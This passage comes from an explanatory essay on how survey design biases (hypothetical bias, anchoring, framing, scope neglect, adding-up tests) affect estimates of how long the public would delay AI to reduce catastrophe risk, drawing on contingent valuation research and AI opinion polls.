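This remedy works best when doing nothing is the obvious default. Someone who is unsure about donating can reasonably count as a no, but neither AI package is an obvious default. If a third of the Australians who chose the ten-year delay were unsure, counting them as opponents would cut support for the delay from 80% to 53%. Counting unsure supporters of "AI now" as votes for delay would raise it instead. Without a real vote to compare with, researchers can't tell which adjustment is right.

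Oath scripts ask respondents to promise to answer truthfully. The same review considers such remedies effective overall, though results vary. It also cites a study in which a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum did better than an oath. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will agree, and they earn more when their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy even for someone who holds a minority view. Calculating the score doesn't require a real choice, so the method could be used in surveys about AI. However, it rewards people for reporting what they think they would choose, and they may be sincerely mistaken.

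The remedy with perhaps the best results is a consequentiality script, a statement to respondents that their answers may influence a decision. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), answers given after such a script were statistically indistinguishable from real choices, whereas reminders and the truth serum removed the bias for only one of the goods tested. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* reports that in Penn and Hu's 2018 review, emphasising consequences reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%.

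That figure is probably too optimistic for a new survey. It comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, and the same caution applies to the lower ratios that Atozou and colleagues found for surveys with a remedy. The script must also be true. Researchers who told people that their answers might delay AI worldwide would be deceiving them, and anyone who realized this might take the rest of the survey less seriously.

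### What nobody can check for AI catastrophe

Researchers cannot calculate a ratio of stated to actual values for AI catastrophe, and ratios from other studies give widely different answers. Suppose a survey finds that people would wait up to ten years for a given cut in risk. Dividing by the median ratio of 1.35 from Murphy and colleagues gives 7.4 years, while dividing by List and Gallet's factor of three gives 3.3 years. Both ratios come mainly from studies involving small sums of money, and nothing shows that either applies to years of delay.

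It is uncertain whether surveys overstate or understate what people would give up. Most studies suggest that people would give up less in reality than they say. But someone who answers a survey without much thought might be willing to give up more after months of debate about a danger that now seems real. In that case, reminding respondents that people usually exaggerate would make their answers less accurate.

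Researchers could partly check survey answers against real choices about AI. They could give people money to keep or donate to safety research, or compare a survey with a local referendum on a data centre. Such tests would show whether people who say they care about AI risk will donate to or vote for a related cause, but not how many years they would wait for a cut in risk from 5% to 0.5%.

Even a national referendum on a ten-year delay would not settle whether people choose in surveys as they would in fact. In a survey, researchers can ask people to assume that the delay lowers the risk to 0.5%, but voters would act on their own beliefs about the risk and about whether other countries would follow. If 80% chose the delay in the survey and 60% voted for it, the gap might come from hypothetical bias, from the campaign, or from voters who did not believe the survey's figures.

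## How wording, reference points and beliefs change the answers

Comparing what people say with what they do makes sense only if they have a preference to report. Many psychologists doubt that people have a preference about a risk as unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe before someone asks them about it.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic present the view that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Economists usually assume instead that people already have a complete ranking of the options and consult it when they choose. An earlier article by Slovic with the same title illustrates the dispute with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks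 the evidence on preferences favours the third umpire's view.

Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals. In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to pay more attention to the chances when they choose, and more to the size of the prize when they set a price. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit this result, but the reversals persisted.

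Preferences can also reverse when payments are delayed. Given a choice between $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher price on the later one.

People also give the most important feature extra weight when they choose between options. In a study of two highway safety programmes, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose that programme. In an AI survey, the most important feature is probably the risk of catastrophe. If so, people would accept a longer delay for each percentage point of risk reduction when choosing between risk packages than when asked directly for the longest acceptable wait. A government could then justify a long or short delay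 by picking the question format.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed that people's valuations can be consistent with each other even when they depend on an arbitrary starting point. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Each student could actually end up buying one of the products. Students with numbers in the top fifth were willing to pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

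Lack of information doesn't explain the result, because it also appeared in an experiment where participants listened to an unpleasant noise before saying what payment they would need to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people treat their first decision as a precedent and keep later ones consistent with it. An AI survey could therefore look sound, with support falling as the delay grows, even if the average trade-off rate depended on the first package people saw.

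Plott later offered a more hopeful account in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people learn what they want through practice. Two research teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008) tested the rival accounts in surveys that gave respondents repeated practice. They rejected both ready-made preferences and coherent arbitrariness, and concluded that preferences converge as people learn. In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish people who discover consistent values through practice from those whose values depend on the preceding price.

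Practice would help less with questions about AI catastrophe. Respondents can get used to the format and notice that an earlier answer was careless, but they can't live through a catastrophe, or through ten years without advanced AI, and then revise their choice. Preferences can also be constructed to different degrees. *Values and preferences* points out that if "constructed" only means sensitive to context, then all preferences are constructed. For a decision about AI, the important question is how far the answers move when researchers change something irrelevant.

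### Anchors

Anchoring is the pull of a number people have just seen. They seem to start from it and adjust too little, as the students did with their social security numbers. Probabilities can act as anchors, just as prices can. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes a forecasting tournament and an accompanying survey of college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of probabilities, including the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Because the researchers changed the format and added examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

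Answers in a trade-off survey will tend to move towards the numbers respondents are shown. If the first task offers a fifty-year delay, ten years may seem short afterwards. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe looks small beside 5%, but would look alarming beside the chance of dying in a plane crash.

### Gains, losses and the status quo

People judge options partly as gains or losses from a reference point, and usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600, 72% preferred the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a one in three chance that nobody would die, only 22% preferred the certain option.

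Researchers could describe a delay in AI as a loss of benefits, such as ten more years without new treatments, or as a way to preserve safety. American pollsters have tended to emphasize safety. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question didn't mention the benefits people would miss. As with Gallup's similar question, respondents may not have seen slower development as a sacrifice. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support would probably be lower if the question were about postponing AI-designed medicines until companies met the standards. A pollster could test this by giving each wording to half of the sample.

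Loss aversion may also explain why people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to half of a group of students and let the group trade. The typical owner wanted about twice as much for a mug as the typical buyer would pay. In 2005, Plott and Zeiler found no significant gap after training people thoroughly in how the pricing worked. When Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated that study in 2011, the gap disappeared for mugs but persisted for lotteries, which are more like risk packages.

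The gap could greatly change a risk limit. Suppose people would wait five years longer for AI to remove one percentage point of risk, but would accept an extra point only if AI arrived ten years sooner. Getting AI ten years earlier would justify two extra points of risk at the first rate and only one at the second. Questions about accepting risk therefore tend to produce stricter limits than questions about giving something up for safety.

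Status quo bias is a preference for what people already have or what happens if they do nothing. In 1989, Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About nine in ten kept what they had, whichever it was, although students who could choose either item split fairly evenly. Plott and Zeiler made this effect disappear too by changing how the experimenters handed out the goods, so it may depend on small cues.

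The status quo for AI isn't obvious. Researchers could accurately describe it as either the present pace of development or the AI people have today. A delay will probably get less support under the first description, where it is a change, than under the second, where it keeps things as they are.

### Order, agreement and protest

Earlier questions affect later answers because people try to be consistent. In a 1948 American survey, 36% said that the United States should let in communist newspaper reporters. When interviewers first asked whether a communist country should let in American reporters, the figure was 73%. In an AI survey, people who have just said that AI should be as safe as flying may refuse a 1% risk to avoid contradicting themselves. Asking about safety first is therefore likely to lengthen the delay people accept, and asking about medical benefits first is likely to shorten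 it. Randomising the order lets researchers measure this effect but doesn't remove it from each person's answers.

Some people agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Schuman and Presser (1981) reported an experiment in which 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. If the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

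Many statements in AI surveys favour caution, so people's habit of agreeing with statements will usually exaggerate support for it. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans in June 2023, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but nobody saw an opposing statement. Before their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and also whether AI is an opportunity or a risk. The second question and choices between risk packages both avoid the problem, because they give people no statement to agree with.

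People give protest answers when they object to the question or the way of paying rather than to the trade-off itself. Someone might value safer AI at more than $200 a year and still reject a $200 tax because they think AI companies should pay for their own testing. Such protests seem likely in the United States, where the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of respondents have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

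Suppose 50% of respondents support the tax, 30% think testing is not worth the money, and 20% protest that the companies should pay instead. Counting the protesters as opponents gives 50% support, and leaving them out gives 62.5%. The lower figure may be a fair forecast of a vote on the tax, but it understates how much people value safety. Asking people why they refused helps separate protesters from those who would not accept any trade-off.

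### Prompted and unprompted concern about AI

Any survey about AI catastrophe draws attention to a danger that many respondents would not have mentioned unprompted. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. In 2023, when YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots.

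The surveys took place a year apart, so the list may not explain the whole difference. But people chose fewer causes from YouGov's list, typically two instead of three, and the share choosing climate change fell to 38% while the share choosing AI rose. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find the danger plausible, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly.

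Questions that mention only AI get far higher figures. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The gap between this and the British 9% doesn't measure a rise in concern, because the countries and dates differ, and a person can be somewhat concerned about AI without putting it among the three most likely causes of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a similar contrast within one set of five countries, where people ranked AI low among the problems facing society, but around 60% expressed concern about losing control of AI in polls that asked about it.

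*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey design that collects both unprompted and prompted answers. Some respondents read about a use of AI and name something that could go wrong, while others read about a particular failure and judge how likely it is. For a government, unprompted answers are a better guide to whether people will notice a decision about AI, while prompted answers, which include all choices between risk packages, are a better guide to what people would want once they were thinking about it.

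### How wording changes estimates of the risk

Wording can change both public and expert estimates on the same topic. Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction from AI twice in 2023, using a verbal scale in April and percentages in June. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and gave random groups different versions of several questions.

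| Respondents | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, on extinction from AI | In words: 66% "not at all likely" | As a percentage: median 15% |
| AI researchers, on extinction or severe disempowerment | From "future AI advances": median 5% | From "human inability to control" advanced AI: median 10% |
| AI researchers, on when AI outperforms people at all work | Every task: 50% chance by 2047 | Every occupation: 50% chance by 2116 |
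| AI researchers, on when AI could do every task | Gave years for set probabilities: 17 years | Gave probabilities for set years: 34 years |

If the two American surveys measured the same belief, at least 16% of adults would both call extinction "not at all likely" and give it a chance of about 15% or more. Some people may use a number such as 15% to mean "probably not" rather than a precise chance.

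In both 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median estimate was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances by any route. As a group, these answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those routes and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning loss of control may make the danger easier to imagine. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sets out a test of whether a related cue, describing AI in human terms, changes public views on subjects such as loss of control.

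The gap of almost seventy years between tasks and occupations is harder to attribute to wording alone. Researchers answered questions about four particular occupations before considering all occupations, so question order may have contributed. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Not every change of wording affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their definition of AI safety research, there was no significant difference in how highly people prioritised the research.

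These effects carry over to trade-off surveys because researchers must choose what level of risk to put in the packages. At the worked example's rate of five years per percentage point, cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths justifies a wait of 22.5 years, while cutting a 10% risk by nine-tenths justifies 45 years. The difference comes entirely from the wording of the expert survey, since the public's preferences are the same in both cases.

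### When respondents don't accept the stated risk

Scenario rejection happens when people answer from their own beliefs instead of the figures in the survey. Respondents have reason to doubt a stated risk of 5%, since experts' estimates range from effectively zero to 99%, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites this disagreement as a reason for governments not to rely on such estimates at all.

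The resulting error can reverse the ranking of two people. In the table, a pessimist and an optimist both assume that a delay would cut the risk by nine-tenths, as in the Australian survey, but each applies that cut to their own estimate of the risk. The researcher divides the longest wait each would accept by the stated cut of 4.5 points.

| | True rate (years per point) | Cut in risk the person has in mind | Longest wait | Rate the researcher calculates |
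|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1 | 50% to 5% (45 points) | 45 years | 10 |
| Optimist | 5 | 0.5% to 0.05% (0.45 points) | 2.25 years | 0.5 |

The optimist would wait five times as long as the pessimist for the same reduction in risk, but appears to care only a twentieth as much because the researcher has mistaken their different beliefs for different preferences.

Stating a number more firmly may not get respondents to accept it. In the tournament Karger reported, 169 forecasters had incentives to persuade one another and to revise their estimates, but their beliefs barely converged. Survey respondents have an easier task because they only have to suppose that the risk is 5%, not believe it. It is uncertain how well people can do this while choosing between futures.

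Beliefs about AI can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and a moderator raised objections. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

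The audience was self-selected, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. The study had no comparison group, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares co-wrote the study. The size of the shift is therefore weak evidence about the wider public, but the study does show that some people, especially newcomers, will change their estimates within about an hour.

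Suppose the same audience had also said how long a delay it would accept to cut the risk by nine-tenths, based on its own estimates of that risk. The rise in the mean estimate would have lengthened the acceptable delay by about 13%, even if nobody's preferences had changed. A researcher who asked only about the delay would have concluded that the event made people more patient. Asking separately about the risk would have shown that they had become more pessimistic.

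Researchers can ask people to estimate the risk themselves, with and without a delay, and to say whether they used the survey's figures when choosing. If everyone used the survey's figures, people who believe the risk is 50% should choose much like those who believe it is 0.5%, provided they care equally about catastrophe. A strong link between beliefs and choices would suggest that many people used their own figures instead, but it wouldn't prove this, because those who dread a catastrophe most may also overestimate its likelihood.

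Researchers also cannot simply replace the stated risk with each person's own estimate, because the estimates depend heavily on the format of the question. Someone who answered 2% might have answered 1 in 30 million on a different form, and the trade-off rate would change by the same factor. The estimates are more useful for comparing people who answered in the same format. The order of the questions matters too, since people who have just committed to an estimate of 50% may find it harder to set that estimate aside.

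Asking people separately how large they think the risk is can also help to explain why their answers sometimes don't change with the stated risk. Suppose one group reads that a delay would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, another reads that it would cut the risk from 10% to 1%, and both accept the same length of delay. People may have paid no attention to the size of the risk, or they may have relied on their own estimates instead of the survey's figures. If people with higher estimates accept longer delays, they are probably responding to those estimates rather than to the stated risk.

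## Scope neglect

Scope neglect occurs when people's valuations change too little, or not at all, as the size of the good or the risk changes. Two groups may be showing it if they accept the same delay for different cuts in risk. Researchers look for it with a scope test, in which they vary the size and check whether answers change accordingly. An external test shows different sizes to different groups, while an internal test shows several sizes to the same people.

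Scope elasticity measures how strongly answers respond. It is the percentage change in stated value for a 1% change in size, so 1 means that value rises in proportion and 0 means no response. From two answers, researchers can calculate it as

elasticity = ln(value 2 ÷ value 1) ÷ ln(size 2 ÷ size 1),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose one group would wait up to ten years to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and another would wait up to 14 years to cut it from 5% to 1%. The larger cut is four times the size but earns only 1.4 times the wait, so the elasticity is 0.24. The trade-off rate is ten years per percentage point in one group and 3.5 in the other, even if both have the same preferences.

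Internal tests are easier to pass, because anyone who sees two sizes can tell that the larger one should be worth more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman therefore gave them little weight. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, answers with a survey in which people were evidently not just saying that more is better. The survey was about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the first two rises highly but the third much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers.

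### The study of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds

The best-known external test arose from the Exxon Valdez dispute. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). Respondents read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, and that the government could require owners to cover the ponds with wire nets. They wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds.

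| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds, as described | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds increased a hundredfold, mean willingness to pay rose by 10%, an elasticity of 0.02, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Allowing for sampling error, the true increase could have been as large as 46%, which is still an elasticity of only 0.08.

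Exxon paid for the research and had circulated a list of topics it wanted studied. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass such a simple test.

Critics have several reasons to discount the result. People filled in the questionnaire by themselves at a mall. Their characteristics and attitudes explained very little of the variation in what they would pay, which Carson sees as a warning sign about the whole study. The descriptions in the second column may also have misled people. Someone who cares about whether the population survives could reasonably treat "much less than 1%" and "less than 1%" as the same harmless loss, although that does not explain why people valued 2% hardly more.

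Desvousges and colleagues also excluded 29% of the answers, including protests, missing amounts and sums they considered implausibly large. They report that other ways of cleaning the data gave similar results. Carson disagrees. In a version of the data without the highest and lowest 10% of answers, he found that payments rose significantly with the percentage of birds saved (p = 0.001). But his equation predicts about $48 for the smallest programme and $64 for the largest, which would save a hundred times as many birds.

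A companion survey on oil spills gave a similar result. People offered no more for a programme covering all spills than for one covering only small spills. Carson objects that the two versions stated different chances of success, so respondents had a reason to value the larger programme less.

### Embedding

The value of a good can also depend on whether people consider it alone or as part of something larger, which psychologists call embedding. For Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, interviewers telephoned three groups and asked about increasingly narrow goods. One group stated what it would pay for environmental services, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. The other groups started further down the list. Carson reproduces the mean answers:

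| Good | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People who considered rescue equipment alone valued it, on average, at nearly nine times as much as people who started with environmental services and narrowed down to it. The median answers differed even more, at $25 and $1. In another study, by Kemp and Maxwell, people valued protection from oil spills off Alaska at $85 when they considered it alone and at 29 cents as a share of a broader environmental budget.

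Carson argues that reading across a row of the table doesn't test scope. Standard economic theory predicts that a good will be worth less to people who have already paid for other things that partly replace it. A proper scope test compares each group's first answer, which was $136 for environmental services, $152 for disaster preparedness and $123 for rescue equipment. Rescue equipment got less than disaster preparedness, as it should. Environmental services also got less, but respondents had little reason to think that "environmental services" included preparing for disasters. The groups were also small, with 66 to 78 people each.

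This defence is theoretically sound, but it gives a government no basis for choosing which number to use. A survey that asks only about AI catastrophe would probably produce a much higher value than one that first asks about all threats to the country and then about AI's share. Both could be legitimate measurements, and the choice between them would largely determine how much safety spending looks worthwhile.

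### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for weak responses to size. These explanations make different predictions, so further questions could help distinguish them.

| Explanation | What people would be doing | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral satisfaction | Paying for the good feeling of helping | Neglect fades when people choose for others and contribute nothing themselves |
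| Mental image | Reacting to one typical victim | A more moving victim raises payments, but a larger number does not |
| Satiation or a limited budget | Wanting little more, or being unable to pay more | Neglect appears mainly at large sizes, or among poorer people |
| Disbelief | Doubting that the larger programme would work | Payments follow the effect that each person expects |
| A poor survey | Missing or misreading the size | Neglect fades when researchers describe the size more clearly |

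Kahneman and Knetsch favour moral satisfaction as the explanation for scope neglect. If saving 2,000 birds already makes people feel that they have done their part, saving 200,000 adds little. Carson replies that economists shouldn't judge motives, since a person who would really pay $80 for a good feeling values the programme at $80. That reply is fair for the programme's total value, but it doesn't justify dividing the $80 by 2,000 to get a price per bird, and a trade-off rate for AI risk requires that kind of division.

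Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, emphasize the mental image more. They argue that the bird survey makes people picture an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that people decide how much to offer based on their feelings about that image, which doesn't include the number of birds. The same pattern appears in studies that don't involve money. For example, people who recall a painful medical procedure judge it mostly by how bad a typical moment was and largely ignore how long it lasted.

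To test whether payments express attitudes in this way, Kahneman and Ritov asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum about 37 public problems. Some said what they would pay, while others rated the problem's importance, their political support for a solution or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The problems ranked similarly on all four measures. Payments correlated at 0.84 with both satisfaction and political support, and at 0.76 with importance. This supports the idea that all the answers reflect a general attitude, but it can't show that moral satisfaction is the cause, because political support predicted payments equally well.

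Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, tested the explanations more directly in 11 experiments. The results generally conflicted with the ideas that people seek a warm glow from giving and that they have a fixed budget for each kind of cause. Baron and Greene favour prominence as the explanation, the tendency to let the most important feature dominate the answer. In one experiment, a tenfold increase in the number of lives saved had no effect on what people would pay.

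Budget limits are also hard to reconcile with the small sums in most of these surveys, since a household that offers $80 to save 2,000 birds could usually afford $100 to save 200,000. Satiation would have odd implications too, as Kahneman and colleagues note. If cleaning a few lakes satisfied all public demand for clean lakes, a polluter could ruin the rest at no loss to anyone. For AI, satiation would mean that people who want the risk cut from 5% to 4% hardly care about the remaining 4%, which few would say if asked. A limit on waiting is much more plausible, because someone aged 60 cannot personally wait 90 years for anything.

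There is some direct evidence that disbelief can cause scope neglect. In a Kentucky survey that Carson describes, people valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. Respondents to an AI survey might likewise believe that a ten-year delay could cut the risk from 5% to 4% but not to 0.5%. They would then accept a similar wait for either promised reduction, even though they care about the size of the risk.

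As an example of a poor survey, Carson cites a pilot study on toxic chemicals in fish that found no difference between a complete and a partial information programme. The difference appeared after the researchers made the questionnaire clearer. Kahneman and colleagues consider it naive to expect better instructions to overcome broad psychological laws, and call inadequate sensitivity inevitable. But in their own evidence, both the size of the population loss and the appeal of the species affected the answers when the same people judged several endangered species with different losses.

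In that experiment, however, people added the two features together instead of multiplying them. A larger loss raised contributions by about the same amount for a popular species as for an obscure one. If people did the same in an AI survey, they would give an extra percentage point of risk about the same weight whether the disaster killed a million people or a billion. An internal scope test that varied only the risk would not reveal this problem.

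Different explanations can be true of different people in the same survey. The mental-image explanation fits the bird study best because the sums were small, the solution was simple, and few people know whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot. Disbelief may matter more for AI because the promised effects are much harder to believe.

### Passing a test of significance

Carson defends the method mainly by listing more than 30 studies, published since the mid-1980s, in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts of a good. In 19 of them, a large part of the value came from people who would never use the good themselves, as with remote forests. He found only a handful of clear failures, mostly in surveys with small samples, poor designs or hurried interviews. Johnston and colleagues also consider it largely established that these surveys can show scope effects.

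This evidence shows that survey answers sometimes respond to size. But a statistically significant result shows only that the elasticity is probably above zero, and a large enough sample will detect even a tiny response. The table gives approximate elasticities, calculated from results reported by Carson and by Kahneman and colleagues.

| Survey | Increase in size | Increase in stated value | Elasticity |
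|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mall survey | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, later interviews | 100 times | 2.0 times | 0.15 |
| Wilderness, one area and all 57 | 57 times | 1.3 times | 0.06 |
| Wilderness, about 10% of the land and all of it | 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |
| Non-fatal road injuries in Britain | 3 times | 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| Deaths from chlorinated drinking water | 600 times | 4.0 times | 0.22 |

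The second row shows that a study can pass with only a weak response to scope. Schkade and Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people, asked them to think aloud as they answered, and found no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson reanalysed their data, taking into account the order of the three numbers, and counts the study as a pass. His equation implies that people would pay twice as much for a hundred times as many birds.

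Carson also cites a review of 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, which correlated at between 0.83 and 0.98. These correlations suggest that surveys rank goods well, but they are much weaker evidence that surveys are sensitive to scope. A survey could correctly value clean air above a fishing trip and still give nearly the same figure for a little clean air as for a lot.

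Choice experiments show respondents several sizes, so they usually find a stronger response to size. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, argues in a 2010 foreword to it that this is closer to how people shop, since shoppers can compare the alternatives in front of them. He also cites evidence that choice experiments may overstate values more than contingent valuation does.

Many choice experiments cannot detect scope neglect because their models rule it out. The straight-line formula in the earlier worked example fixes the elasticity at 1. Dugstad and colleagues (2021) reviewed choice experiments on the environment and found that many did the same. When researchers used more flexible models, the elasticity tended to be below 1. In the team's own data on renewable energy in Norway, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.58, which they considered plausible.

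Elasticities of that size would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose the public would wait ten years to cut the risk by 4.5 points, and the elasticity is 0.2. They would then wait 6.4 years for a cut of half a point, a ninth of the size. This is nearly 13 years per point, compared with 2.2 for the larger cut. A government that applied the rate from the larger cut to the smaller one would conclude that people would wait only 1.1 years.

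### The adding-up test

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, argue that researchers should judge whether people's stated values change enough with the scope of the good, not just whether they change at all. They found that the vast majority of published scope tests don't provide the information needed to judge this, and identified only three studies that do.

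Their standard is the adding-up test, which the economist Peter Diamond proposed in the 1990s. It requires that the amount people will pay for a whole programme equal what they will pay for one part plus what they will pay for the rest once they have the first part. The amounts need not be proportional to the programme's size. If the second half is worth less to people who already have the first, they will offer less for it and the sums will still match.

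To test this for AI, a researcher would need three groups of respondents. The first would say how long it would wait to cut the risk from 5% to 1%, and the second how long it would wait to cut it from 5% to 3%. The third would imagine that society had already waited long enough to reach 3%, and say how much longer it would wait to reach 1%. If the answers were ten, eight and seven years, the two smaller cuts would add up to 15 years but the full cut only to ten, so the survey would fail the test. That result would suggest that a researcher could make the public look more patient by dividing a policy into stages.

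Carson had already objected that Diamond's version depends on strong assumptions about what people value. Applied to the birds, it treats preventing 2,000 deaths as equivalent to adding 2,000 birds to the population. Someone who feels responsible for deaths caused by industry would reasonably disagree. The third group also has a hard task, since its members must imagine that they already have something and have given something up for it.

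Desvousges, Mathews and Train accepted that one survey on water pollution, published in 2009, had found a significant scope effect, but they considered the effect too small. The researchers who ran the survey replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the criticism was invalid because their critics had misinterpreted the survey.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, tested whether the values people placed on parts of a set of water quality improvements added up to the value they placed on the whole. The values did not add up, even though the survey followed Carson and Groves's advice on giving respondents a reason to answer truthfully. Either people had not answered truthfully or their preferences did not follow the standard theory, and in both cases it would be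 wrong to treat the result as an ordinary price.

In *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, the economist John Whitehead blames the data, in which support sometimes rose with the price, responded weakly to it overall and remained high even at the highest price. When many people still say yes to the highest price, nobody knows how much more they would have paid, so the estimate of average willingness to pay depends on the statistical method. For example, in the Exxon-funded survey on oil spills, 34% agreed to pay $1,000 when asked yes or no, but only 3% named a sum that high when they chose their own figure.

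Whitehead tried three other common methods, and two showed no significant difference between the whole and the sum of its parts. This weakens the case that the survey failed, but it is poor evidence that the survey passed, because imprecise estimates often show no significant difference. His critics later found a mistake in his analysis and alleged 11 others. Whitehead (2024) accepts the mistake, says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged, and defends most of the other points as standard practice. Researchers who specialise in this test therefore disagree about how to interpret its most prominent application.

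### Small changes in the risk of death

It is debatable how much more a larger programme for birds or lakes should be worth. Economic theory is much clearer about small changes in a person's own risk of death. It implies that willingness to pay should be nearly proportional to the size of the change.

Suppose someone would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Having paid, they are $100 poorer and very slightly more likely to survive. Otherwise their situation is the same, so another cut of 1 in 10,000 should be worth almost another $100. In symbols,

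willingness to pay ≈ V × cut in risk,

where V is the value of a statistical life. V depends on how much worse death is than survival and on how much the person would miss an extra dollar. Neither changes noticeably when the risk moves by a few in 10,000.

Ten such cuts should therefore be worth almost $1,000. A person with an income of $50,000, whose willingness to pay falls in line with the money they have left, would pay about $990 in total. A survey might instead find that one group pays $100 for a cut of 1 in 10,000 and another pays $150 for a cut of 10 in 10,000:

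- $100 ÷ (1/10,000) = $1 million
- $150 ÷ (10/10,000) = $150,000

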